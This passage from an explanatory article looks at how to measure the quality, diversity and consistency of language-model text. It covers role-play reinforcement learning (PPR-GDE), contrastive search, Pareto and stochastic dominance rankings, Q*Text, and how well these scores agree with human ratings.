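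In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a model judge sorts 20 answers to a question into groups in which any two answers are compatible, instead of grouping them by meaning. The entropy of the groups measures incoherence. "Try physiotherapy" and "ask about anti-inflammatory drugs" have different meanings but are compatible, so giving both answers would increase semantic entropy but not incoherence.

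| Method | Two answers share a group if | High entropy counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Each entails the other | A likely error |
| Tan and colleagues | Each entails the other | Creativity |
| *An Investigation of Model Coherence* | They are compatible | Incoherence |
| GroupEval | They have the same topic, purpose, genre and structure | Diversity |

### How closely repeated answers agree

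Researchers also use embedding similarity to measure both diversity and consistency. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each. They also rephrased each question in five ways, such as adding "think step by step", and ran every version 30 times. They reported consistency scores between 0.93 and 0.97 and described both models as stable sources.

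Those scores are cosine similarities rescaled with the formula (s + 1)/2, so the unscaled similarities are about 0.86 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues used similarities above 0.8 as evidence of an Artificial Hivemind. The two sets of numbers come from different embedding models and can't be compared exactly, but such high similarity would worry someone studying brainstorming and is reassuring in public health.

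Answers with high similarity scores can still disagree on the point that matters. An answer saying H5N1 can pass through breast milk and one saying it can't would share most of their vocabulary and background. To compare rephrased versions of a question, the researchers first averaged the 30 embeddings for each version, which cancels much of the random variation. This may partly explain why GPT-5 scored higher across versions than across repeats of one question.

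Agreement also depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average similarity was 0.921 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. The lower score may reflect several acceptable explanations, conflicting ones, or both, and it can't distinguish between these cases.

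### Training role-playing models for quality and diversity

Role-playing needs agreement and variety at once. A model that plays the poet Li Bai should stay in character every time, but a user who asks the same question twice doesn't want the same speech. A study from May 2026, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trains small models for both with a reinforcement learning method called PPR-GDE. For each prompt, training works as follows:

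1. The model writes eight answers, and a program splits them into random pairs.
2. A model judge picks the better answer in each pair, then judges the pair again in the opposite order. If the verdicts conflict, neither answer counts in the update.
3. A losing answer gets −γ, where γ is a fixed reward. A winner gets γ multiplied by the length of the shortest winner and divided by its own length, so long-winded winners earn less.
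4. The program also splits the answers into subgroups and measures how far each answer's embedding lies from the average of its subgroup. The closest answer gets a diversity reward of 0 and the furthest gets 1. If the distances hardly differ, every answer in the subgroup gets 0.
5. Each answer's total is its preference reward plus λ times its diversity reward. Training makes answers with above-average totals more probable and the others less probable.

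Suppose γ and λ are both 1, and two winners have 100 and 200 words. Their preference rewards are 1 and 0.5. If the shorter answer is the most typical of its subgroup and the longer one is the most unusual, their totals are 1 and 1.5, so the longer one gets more. With these weights, diversity can change the order among winners, but a loser always gets less than any winner, because even the most unusual loser gets at most −1 + 1 = 0.

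The study measures three properties:

- **Role-playing quality.** A model judge gives scores from 0 to 5 for the character's way of speaking (CUS), for whether the content is factually reasonable regardless of style (RAW), and for the character's own knowledge and memories (SPE).
- **Multi-turn consistency.** A model trained to rate role-playing gives scores from 1 to 5 for how much of the character's knowledge comes through, whether it is accurate, and whether the character's speech fits the persona.
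- **Diversity.** The measures are distinct-2, Chamfer distance and the number of clusters that the answers' embeddings form.

The researchers compared PPR-GDE with the untrained starting models and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In both methods, the judge scored each answer on its own. The table leaves out PPO.

| Model | Training | CUS | RAW | SPE | Multi-turn average | Clusters |
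|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 3.21 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 4.81 | 2.44 | 4.66 | 2.70 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | PPR-GDE | 4.94 | 2.82 | 4.86 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 3.38 | 1.79 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 3.53 |
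| Qwen3 0.6B | GRPO | 4.80 | 2.99 | 4.66 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | PPR-GDE | 4.97 | 2.25 | 4.94 | 2.83 | 2.04 |

Training improved role-playing and multi-turn consistency but reduced the number of clusters in every case. PPR-GDE lost less variety than GRPO, ending with 15%, 26% and 47% more clusters on the three models. Its lead over GRPO in multi-turn consistency was clear on the two smaller models but negligible on the largest.

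The cost appears in RAW. The paper attributes it to the diversity reward, on the basis of a test with the 3B model:

| Version | CUS | RAW | SPE | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |
| Without the diversity reward | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
| Diversity reward, but single scores instead of pairs | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |

Removing the diversity reward raised RAW by 0.21, which supports the paper's explanation. But the version with by far the most clusters also has a higher RAW than the full method, which is hard to explain if variety itself harms factual content. GRPO, which has no diversity reward, scored even lower on this model, at 2.51, so much of the loss on the two larger models seems to come from training for the role in general. On the smallest model, every kind of training improved RAW.

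The diversity reward may itself still do some harm. Part of the training data consists of commonsense questions asked of a character, and the reward pushes the answers apart in meaning even when they should agree on the content. Neither the diversity metrics, which compare whole answers, nor the multi-turn scores, which rate each conversation separately, can detect this. A character who names a different birthplace in each new conversation could score well on both.

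The printed examples suggest that PPR-GDE can also make individual answers longer and more repetitive. When asked which behaviour is immoral, an emperor character trained with GRPO gave three short, nearly identical answers. The PPR-GDE answers differ more from one another, but they are far longer, and one repeats a full sentence word for word. On the two larger models, PPR-GDE also scored lower than GRPO on distinct-2, so answers with more varied meanings can still be repetitive in wording.

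### Dhingra's argument that the task decides

In April 2026, Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argued that variation is neither good nor bad until someone states what the task is for. The title refers to four aims:

| Aim | Variation between answers | Sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Bad: hallucination ("madness") | Good |
| Usefulness and creativity | Good: new ideas ("magic") | Bad |
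| Fair representation of groups | Good | Bad: stereotypes and erasure ("sin") |
| Safety | Bad | Good: reliable behaviour ("heaven") |

A single prompt can involve several aims, as in Dhingra's example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Accuracy requires every answer to give the same verified facts about drugs and their interactions. Safety requires every answer to avoid dangerous doses. Usefulness calls for a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. An evaluator therefore can't choose a metric by labeling the whole prompt "factual" or "open-ended".

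The example also shows that variety can lie within an answer or between answers. If each of ten answers covers the same six treatments, every user gets the full range, even if the answers are identical. A benchmark that only counts different answers, such as NoveltyBench, would give ten identical answers its lowest diversity score. Dhingra distinguishes these two kinds of variety and notes that current models tend to combine several views in one answer.

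Dhingra acknowledges that the framework identifies conflicts between aims without resolving them. The framework also doesn't specify how to measure anything or who decides which aims apply.

### What practitioners want to keep stable

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, ten of them PhD students. The researchers wanted consistent answers for facts and varied ones for creative writing and synthetic data. For those who built systems for end users, consistency meant keeping the meaning or logic stable while the style and phrasing could change. The paper credits this last point to one participant, so it is a useful description of a need but weak evidence of how many users share it.

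A model can repeat the same answer in different words when an open-ended prompt calls for different answers. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it chose Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and varied only the phrasing. One participant wondered whether stories counted as similar if they had many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. That depends on whether names matter to the person who will use the stories.

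The researchers also built a tool that merges many outputs into one graph of shared and branching phrases. In a test, 36 people picked the more diverse of two sets 12 percentage points more accurately with the graph than with a plain list. The test defined the more diverse set as the one generated at the higher temperature, so it partly measures the ability to spot variety in wording. People did better with the list on questions about details, such as which prompt mentioned a name more often.

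### Measuring the fixed and variable parts separately

Dhingra's argument and the interviews suggest a rule for evaluators: decide what must stay the same and what may vary, then measure each with a method that looks only at that part. Suppose a model answers the chronic-pain question ten times:

| Part of the answer | Should it vary? | Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for one painkiller | No | Nine agree, one gives double the limit | 0.33 |
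| Advice to see a doctor | No | All ten include it | 0 |
| Treatment discussed first | It may | Groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Exact wording | It may | All ten differ | 2.30 |

The most dangerous difference has the second-lowest entropy, and it would hardly change an embedding of each whole answer. Grouping the answers by exact wording would produce the maximum disagreement score, but most of that disagreement would be harmless.

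Farquhar and colleagues used a procedure of this kind on biographies written by GPT-4. They extracted 150 factual claims about 21 people, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. If they had regenerated each sentence instead, one new sentence might have described the person's family and the next their profession, which would show only that the order of topics is flexible. Semantic entropy over the answers detected false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was true.

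Li, Dai and Li's training varied the wording and kept the meaning fixed, which suggests that developers can control wording and meaning separately. The diversity reward in the role-playing study does not require any part of the answer to stay the same. Developers could apply it only to prompts without an expected answer, or add a penalty when the eight answers disagree on a fact about the character.

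Even with this rule, an evaluator has to check the fixed part against a trusted source, because ten answers can agree on a wrong dose. Some questions also have more than one right answer. Dhingra's example is who was president of the United States in 2025, which is Joe Biden before 20 January and Donald Trump from then on. If five of ten answers name Biden and five name Trump, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for a model that splits evenly between a right and a wrong name. The link between each name and its dates should stay fixed here, and an answer that gives both names would be better than any of the ten.

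## Ranking text generators on several metrics at once

An evaluator who scores each system's quality, diversity and consistency separately still has to decide which system is best. In this invented example, all scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is better.

| System | Quality | Diversity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 |

One system dominates another if it scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. B beats C on every metric, so B dominates C and is the better choice of the two whichever property matters most. A has better quality and consistency than B and C but worse diversity, so A is incomparable with both, meaning that neither system in each pair dominates the other. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered is a partial order. The systems that no other system dominates, here A and B, make up the Pareto front.

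To pick a single winner, the evaluator has to decide how much each metric counts. With weights q, d and c for quality, diversity and consistency, A has a higher weighted average than B if 2q + c is greater than 4d. B therefore wins with equal weights, and A wins if quality counts double. No set of positive weights puts C ahead of B.

Real metrics also have different scales, so evaluators normalise them before averaging. Min-max normalisation turns each score into (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which gives the best system in the pool a 1 and the worst a 0. The result therefore depends on which systems are in the pool. The last row below adds a fourth system, D, with scores of 1, 3 and 1.

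| Calculation | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.67 | 7.00 | 6.00 | B |
| Quality counts double | 7.00 | 6.75 | 5.75 | A |
| Min-max, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.25 | A |
| Min-max, equal weights, with D in the pool | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | B |

All three other systems dominate D, so nobody would choose it, yet adding it changes the winner. D stretches the ranges of quality and consistency, which shrinks A's lead on both. Dominance doesn't have this problem, because whether one system dominates another depends only on those two systems' scores.

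### Contrastive search and its three metrics

Many comparisons of decoding methods report coherence, diversity and MAUVE together. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, used this combination to test a new decoding method, contrastive search. The method takes the model's k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) p(v) − α max s(v, xⱼ),

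where p(v) is the model's probability for candidate v, and s(v, xⱼ) is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of v and of an earlier token xⱼ. The maximum runs over all earlier tokens, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose the text so far is "the owl sat on the" and α is 0.6. The model gives "owl" a probability of 0.4 and "roof" 0.2. The highest similarity to an earlier token is 0.95 for "owl", which has already appeared, and 0.40 for "roof". "Owl" scores 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.41 and "roof" scores 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.40 = −0.16, so the method picks "roof", whereas greedy decoding would have picked "owl".

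The penalty in contrastive search works only if the model represents different tokens differently. In the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the same sentence had similarities above 0.95, and contrastive search still produced repetitive text until the model was trained with an added objective that pushed the representations apart. Su and Collier (2022) later examined 38 models in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* and found the problem only in the small and medium English GPT-2 models. The others could use contrastive search without extra training.

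Of the three metrics, diversity here means a lack of within-text repetition, and MAUVE measures closeness to a set of human texts. Coherence was originally the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. Su and Collier replaced this with the average log probability of the continuation under OPT, an open model from Meta. They tested GPT-2 Large on web text, with these results (higher is better in every column):

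| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.0 | 5.2 | −0.46 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 91.3 | 89.6 | −2.35 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 93.6 | 87.9 | −2.88 |
| Contrastive search | 92.5 | 87.3 | −1.52 |

No method in the table dominates another. Beam search has the best coherence because its repetitive text is easy to predict. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) reports good coherence for greedy decoding too, and explains that a text repeating one sentence can't drift off topic.

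Contrastive decoding picks tokens that a large model finds much more probable than a small one does. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared it with contrastive search on news, Wikipedia and stories. Contrastive search had better diversity and coherence in all three, but contrastive decoding scored 8 to 13 points higher on MAUVE, so neither was better on every metric. Four human raters compared continuations of 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65% to 69% of cases, against 30% to 33% for contrastive decoding.

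Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences. Su co-invented contrastive search, but the raters came from an outside company and saw the texts in random order. MAUVE did match the raters' preferences on another pair of methods, ranking contrastive decoding above top-p in all three domains.

### Ranking 354 methods by dominance

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, applied dominance on a large scale. They combined six models with 59 decoding settings, which gave 354 methods:

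| Decoding method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Contrastive search | 35 (seven values of k, five of α) |
| Top-k | 7 |
| Beam search | 6 |
| Temperature | 6 |
| Top-p | 5 |

The models were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Mistral, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek, Qwen 2 and Falcon 2 models with 7 to 11 billion. Each method continued 5,261 prompts from news, Wikipedia and books, for a total of about 1.86 million texts of up to 256 tokens. The metrics were coherence under OPT, diversity and perplexity. The researchers wanted to compare methods on each prompt, so they left out MAUVE, which scores a whole set of texts.

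Perplexity and coherence are both calculated from the average log probability, so two of the three metrics give better scores to predictable text. They would rank texts identically if the same model calculated both, but here OPT calculates coherence, and the paper describes perplexity as predictability under the generating model.

One method beats another on a prompt if it scores better on at least one metric and worse on none. This rarely gives a clear winner. On the 1,314 Wikipedia prompts, one method beat the other at least 90% of the time in only 75 of the 62,481 possible pairs of methods.

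To get a full ranking anyway, the researchers used the extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a worth π. The probability that method i beats method j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

where ν reflects how common ties are, and a prompt on which the metrics disagree counts as a tie. If the worths are 0.04 and 0.01 and ν is 7.5, the first method wins 20% of the time, loses 5% and ties 75%. The model then ranks the first method above the second, even though most comparisons between them had no winner.

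Over all prompts, Mistral with contrastive search at α = 0.4 and k = 10 had the highest worth, 0.038. GPT2-XL with contrastive search at α = 1.0 and k = 20 had the lowest, 0.00008. The best setting for Mistral changed with the type of text. Mistral with beam search also took eighth to eleventh place, although beam search tends to repeat itself. This is probably because repetitive text scores well on both predictability metrics, so a more varied method can't dominate it.

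A third approach looks for the most typical partial order. Each prompt produces one partial order of the methods, and union-free generic depth (ufg-depth) measures how central an order is among those observed. An order lies between a group of others if it contains every ranking they all share and only rankings that at least one of them has. Suppose one prompt shows only that X beats Y, and another shows only that X beats Z. The order with no rankings lies between these two, but an order in which Y beats Z does not. The depth of an order is roughly the share of such groups that it lies between, weighted by how often their members occur.

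The computation needed grows very quickly with the amount of data, so the researchers applied the method to only the top four text generators on the Wikipedia prompts. The order with the greatest depth, 0.977, ranked none of the four above another, which the researchers interpreted as showing that they are incomparable. But this order occurred on only one of the 1,314 prompts. The order with the lowest depth was the most common, occurring on 646 prompts. It ranked Mistral with contrastive search at α = 0.4 and k = 3 above the same model at k = 20.

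The paper explains that depth gives little weight to frequency, and that most groups of orders have no ranking in common, so the empty order lies between nearly all of them. The count is more useful for choosing between those two settings because it shows that one beat the other on about half of the prompts and that the reverse was too rare to be typical.

### Q*Text: one score with penalties for extremes

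Dominance does not show how much better one method is than another. For that purpose, the same paper proposed Q*Text, which combines the three metrics into one number:

Q*Text = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ exp(−αᵢ(Mᵢ − μᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ.

M₁, M₂ and M₃ are perplexity, coherence and diversity after min-max normalisation, with perplexity reversed so that higher is better. Each metric has a weight w, a target μ and a penalty strength α. The exponential is a Gaussian penalty, which equals 1 at the target and falls towards 0 as the metric moves away from it. The researchers searched for the nine values that gave the highest rank correlation with human quality ratings, and reached a correlation of 0.55 on those same ratings.

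| Metric | Weight | Target | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.586 | 0.458 | 2.579 |
| Coherence | 0.834 | 0.000 | 1.496 |
| Diversity | 3.853 | 0.854 | 7.370 |

Suppose one text has normalised scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, in the order of the table, and a looping text has 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1. Both average 0.67, and neither dominates the other. The penalty multiplies the looping text's diversity score by 0.015, and its Q*Text is 0.10, compared with 0.69 for the other text.

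Diversity has 73% of the total weight, so the tuned score mostly measures within-text repetition. Although the target for coherence is zero, coherence contributes most to the score at about 0.58, because the formula multiplies the penalty by the metric's own value.

Q*Text penalises both loops and gibberish. For a prompt about the career of an officer named Headlam, the Llama 3 beam search continuation listed one numbered battalion after another and scored 0.02, as did two gibberish continuations. The human continuation scored 87.33. GPT2-XL's continuation, which put the officer in the US Army in Germany, scored 86.69, since none of the metrics measures factual accuracy. These scores appear to be out of 100, but with the tuned values the formula can't produce more than about 77, so they must come from a different scaling or another version of the score.

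The winning settings are also uncertain. With k = 1, contrastive search has only one candidate, so α should make no difference and the output should match greedy decoding. Yet the published results at k = 1 vary greatly with α. Mistral's Bradley-Terry worth is 0.0126 at α = 0.4 and 0.0005 at α = 1.0. On the Wikipedia prompts, the only pairs in which one method dominated the other every time were pairs of k = 1 settings. Settings with k = 1 also produced the best text by Q*Text on 72% of all prompts. The software may have worked differently from the formula, or the labels may be wrong. The broader finding, that extreme penalties with a large k produce gibberish, does not depend on these settings.

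### Generalised stochastic dominance

Averaging human ratings is also a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that only their order counts. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. In contrast, the size of a gap in an automatic score such as Q*Text is usually treated as meaningful.

Stochastic dominance compares two sets of ratings without assuming equal steps. Suppose three methods each write four texts:

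| Method | Ratings | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Y | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Z | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

X has at least as large a share of ratings as Y at or above every level, so its average is at least as high on any scale that gives higher ratings higher values. X and Z both average 4, but neither dominates the other. Z is better if a 5 is worth much more than a 4, and X is better if a 1 is especially bad.

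Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used a generalised version that handles several metrics with different kinds of scale. It works as follows:

1. Give each text a list of scores. The study used Q*Text and the ratings of two people.
2. Treat one text as at least as good as another only if all three of its scores are at least as high.
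3. Compare the sizes of two improvements only where the scores allow it. An improvement from 0.3 to 0.7 on Q*Text and from 2 to 4 with both raters is at least as large as one from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 3 to 4. Its Q*Text gap is wider, and its ratings cover the whole range of the other.
4. Consider every way of turning the lists into single numbers that respects steps 2 and 3.
5. Say that one method dominates another if its average is at least as high under all of them.

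The front consists of the methods that no other method strictly dominates. This replaces a single choice of weights with every choice consistent with the data. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a related test that accounts for dependence between the metrics.

The 2025 study tested whether human text belongs on the front. Qwen 2.5 7B continued 50 prompts from news and Wikipedia with each of five decoding methods, and the original human continuations made a sixth group. Two of the study's authors rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. For each decoding method, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the method dominated human text at the 5% level, so human text belongs on the front.

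This is a weak conclusion, because a place on the front only means that nothing else is better in every respect. The average ratings are more informative, at 3.26 for human text and 2.69 for the best decoding method. The researchers also calculated that at most one of the 50 prompts could come from a different source without the result losing its significance. Few papers on text generation combine several metrics into one comparison, and the same paper's survey found that their share fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024.

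### Testing the scores against human ratings

In September 2026, Garcés Arias used the same texts and ratings to test how well automatic scores predict quality. The main analysis covered only the 250 machine texts. It used an untuned version of Q*Text, with all weights and penalty strengths set to 1 and all targets set to 0.5.

The study also proposed scores based on aligning curves that show how a text's diversity and coherence change as it grows. An algorithm stretches the curves to match them up and measures how far a machine text's curves lie from those of the 50 human texts. The table shows rank correlations with the average of the two ratings.

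| Score | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q*Text, untuned | 0.612 | 0.510 to 0.677 |
| Alignment of diversity with human texts | 0.536 | 0.442 to 0.615 |
| Diversity of the finished text | 0.511 | 0.383 to 0.615 |
| Alignment of coherence with human texts | 0.146 | 0.012 to 0.285 |

Of these metrics, Q*Text had the highest correlation with the raters' scores, but its lead over diversity alignment was within the margin of error. Simply counting repeated n-grams in the finished text did almost as well as diversity alignment. The coherence of the finished text had correlations of −0.23 and −0.05 with the two raters' scores, so more predictable text did not get better ratings.

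MAUVE ranked the five decoding methods very differently from the raters:

| Decoding method | Average rating | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 2.69 | 0.023 |
| Top-k | 2.54 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 2.42 | 0.321 |
| Contrastive search | 2.30 | 0.092 |
| Beam search | 2.00 | 0.101 |

The method with the best ratings had the lowest MAUVE score, and the one with the worst ratings had the second highest. The rank correlation between ratings and MAUVE is −0.7. This is not a fair test of MAUVE, because each score compared only 50 generated texts with 50 human ones, while the original experiments used 5,000 generated texts per setting. The texts scored here also included their prompts and some labels. Contrastive search came fourth, although it did well with readers in 2022, when the model and the competing methods were different.

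All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, 50 English prompts and one setting per decoding method. The two raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa (which counts close ratings as partial agreement) of 0.324. They were within one point of each other on 83% of the texts, but the averages for the five methods span only 0.69 points, so one point is a large difference.

The correlations also depended on the rater. The diversity of the finished text had a correlation of 0.56 with one rater and 0.28 with the other, while Q*Text had 0.60 and 0.44. Garcés Arias warns against treating the average as a stable preference. Since both raters helped develop the evaluation methods, readers from outside the field might judge the texts differently.

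### Adding a count of contradictions

None of these rankings measures contradictions. Coherence here means that another model finds the text predictable, and a contradiction can be predictable. If a story says that Mara has never married and later has her show the brass key to her husband, the wording is ordinary and repeats little, so the text could score well on coherence, perplexity and diversity. A human rater might notice the contradiction, but only the stochastic dominance test and the tuning of Q*Text's parameters use human ratings, and those ratings were for overall quality.

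An evaluator could add the error density from ConStory-Bench as another metric, where lower is better. Li, Guo and colleagues designed that benchmark for long stories, and continuations of 256 tokens would be too short for it because most would contain no contradictions and tie at zero. When a model writes much less than the prompt asked for, Li, Yang and colleagues interpret error density together with length, so that the model doesn't look consistent just because it stopped early.

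The MUSE study of multi-stage story writing shows how dominance would work with such a metric. It tested four models, each with a single prompt and with the MUSE system, and three of these eight combinations are dominated. GPT-5.4 with a single prompt, for example, had lower quality and more errors than GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. The other five form the front, from GPT-5.5 with a single prompt (quality 83.0, error density 0.067) to GPT-5.5 with MUSE (89.2 and 2.117). The user still has to choose between consistency and quality among these five. The result is tentative, because the error densities rest on only 38 stories and the quality scores come from a different set of prompts.

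Each added metric makes it rarer for one method to dominate another, because the dominant method must score at least as well on every metric. Evaluators could offset this by dropping either coherence or perplexity, which largely measure the same thing.

Adding error density to Q*Text would be harder. Min-max normalisation is sensitive to extreme values, and one older system in the MUSE comparison had a density of 13.4. With that system included, the lowest density, 0.067, scores 1 and a density of 0.520 scores 0.966, so an almost eightfold difference nearly disappears. The evaluator could take logarithms first or set fixed limits for the normalisation. The Gaussian penalty would need a target of 1, because a story can't have too few contradictions. Choosing the weight would require ratings from people who had read whole stories and looked for errors.

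Generalised stochastic dominance can use the number of contradictions without any of these choices by treating it as ordinal. Two contradictions are worse than one, but not necessarily twice as bad, since a change of eye colour matters less than a dead character who returns without explanation. Another option is to set a maximum error density, remove the systems that exceed it and rank the rest on quality and diversity. The limit depends on the use, and would be stricter for a shop's chatbot than for a tool that suggests plots.
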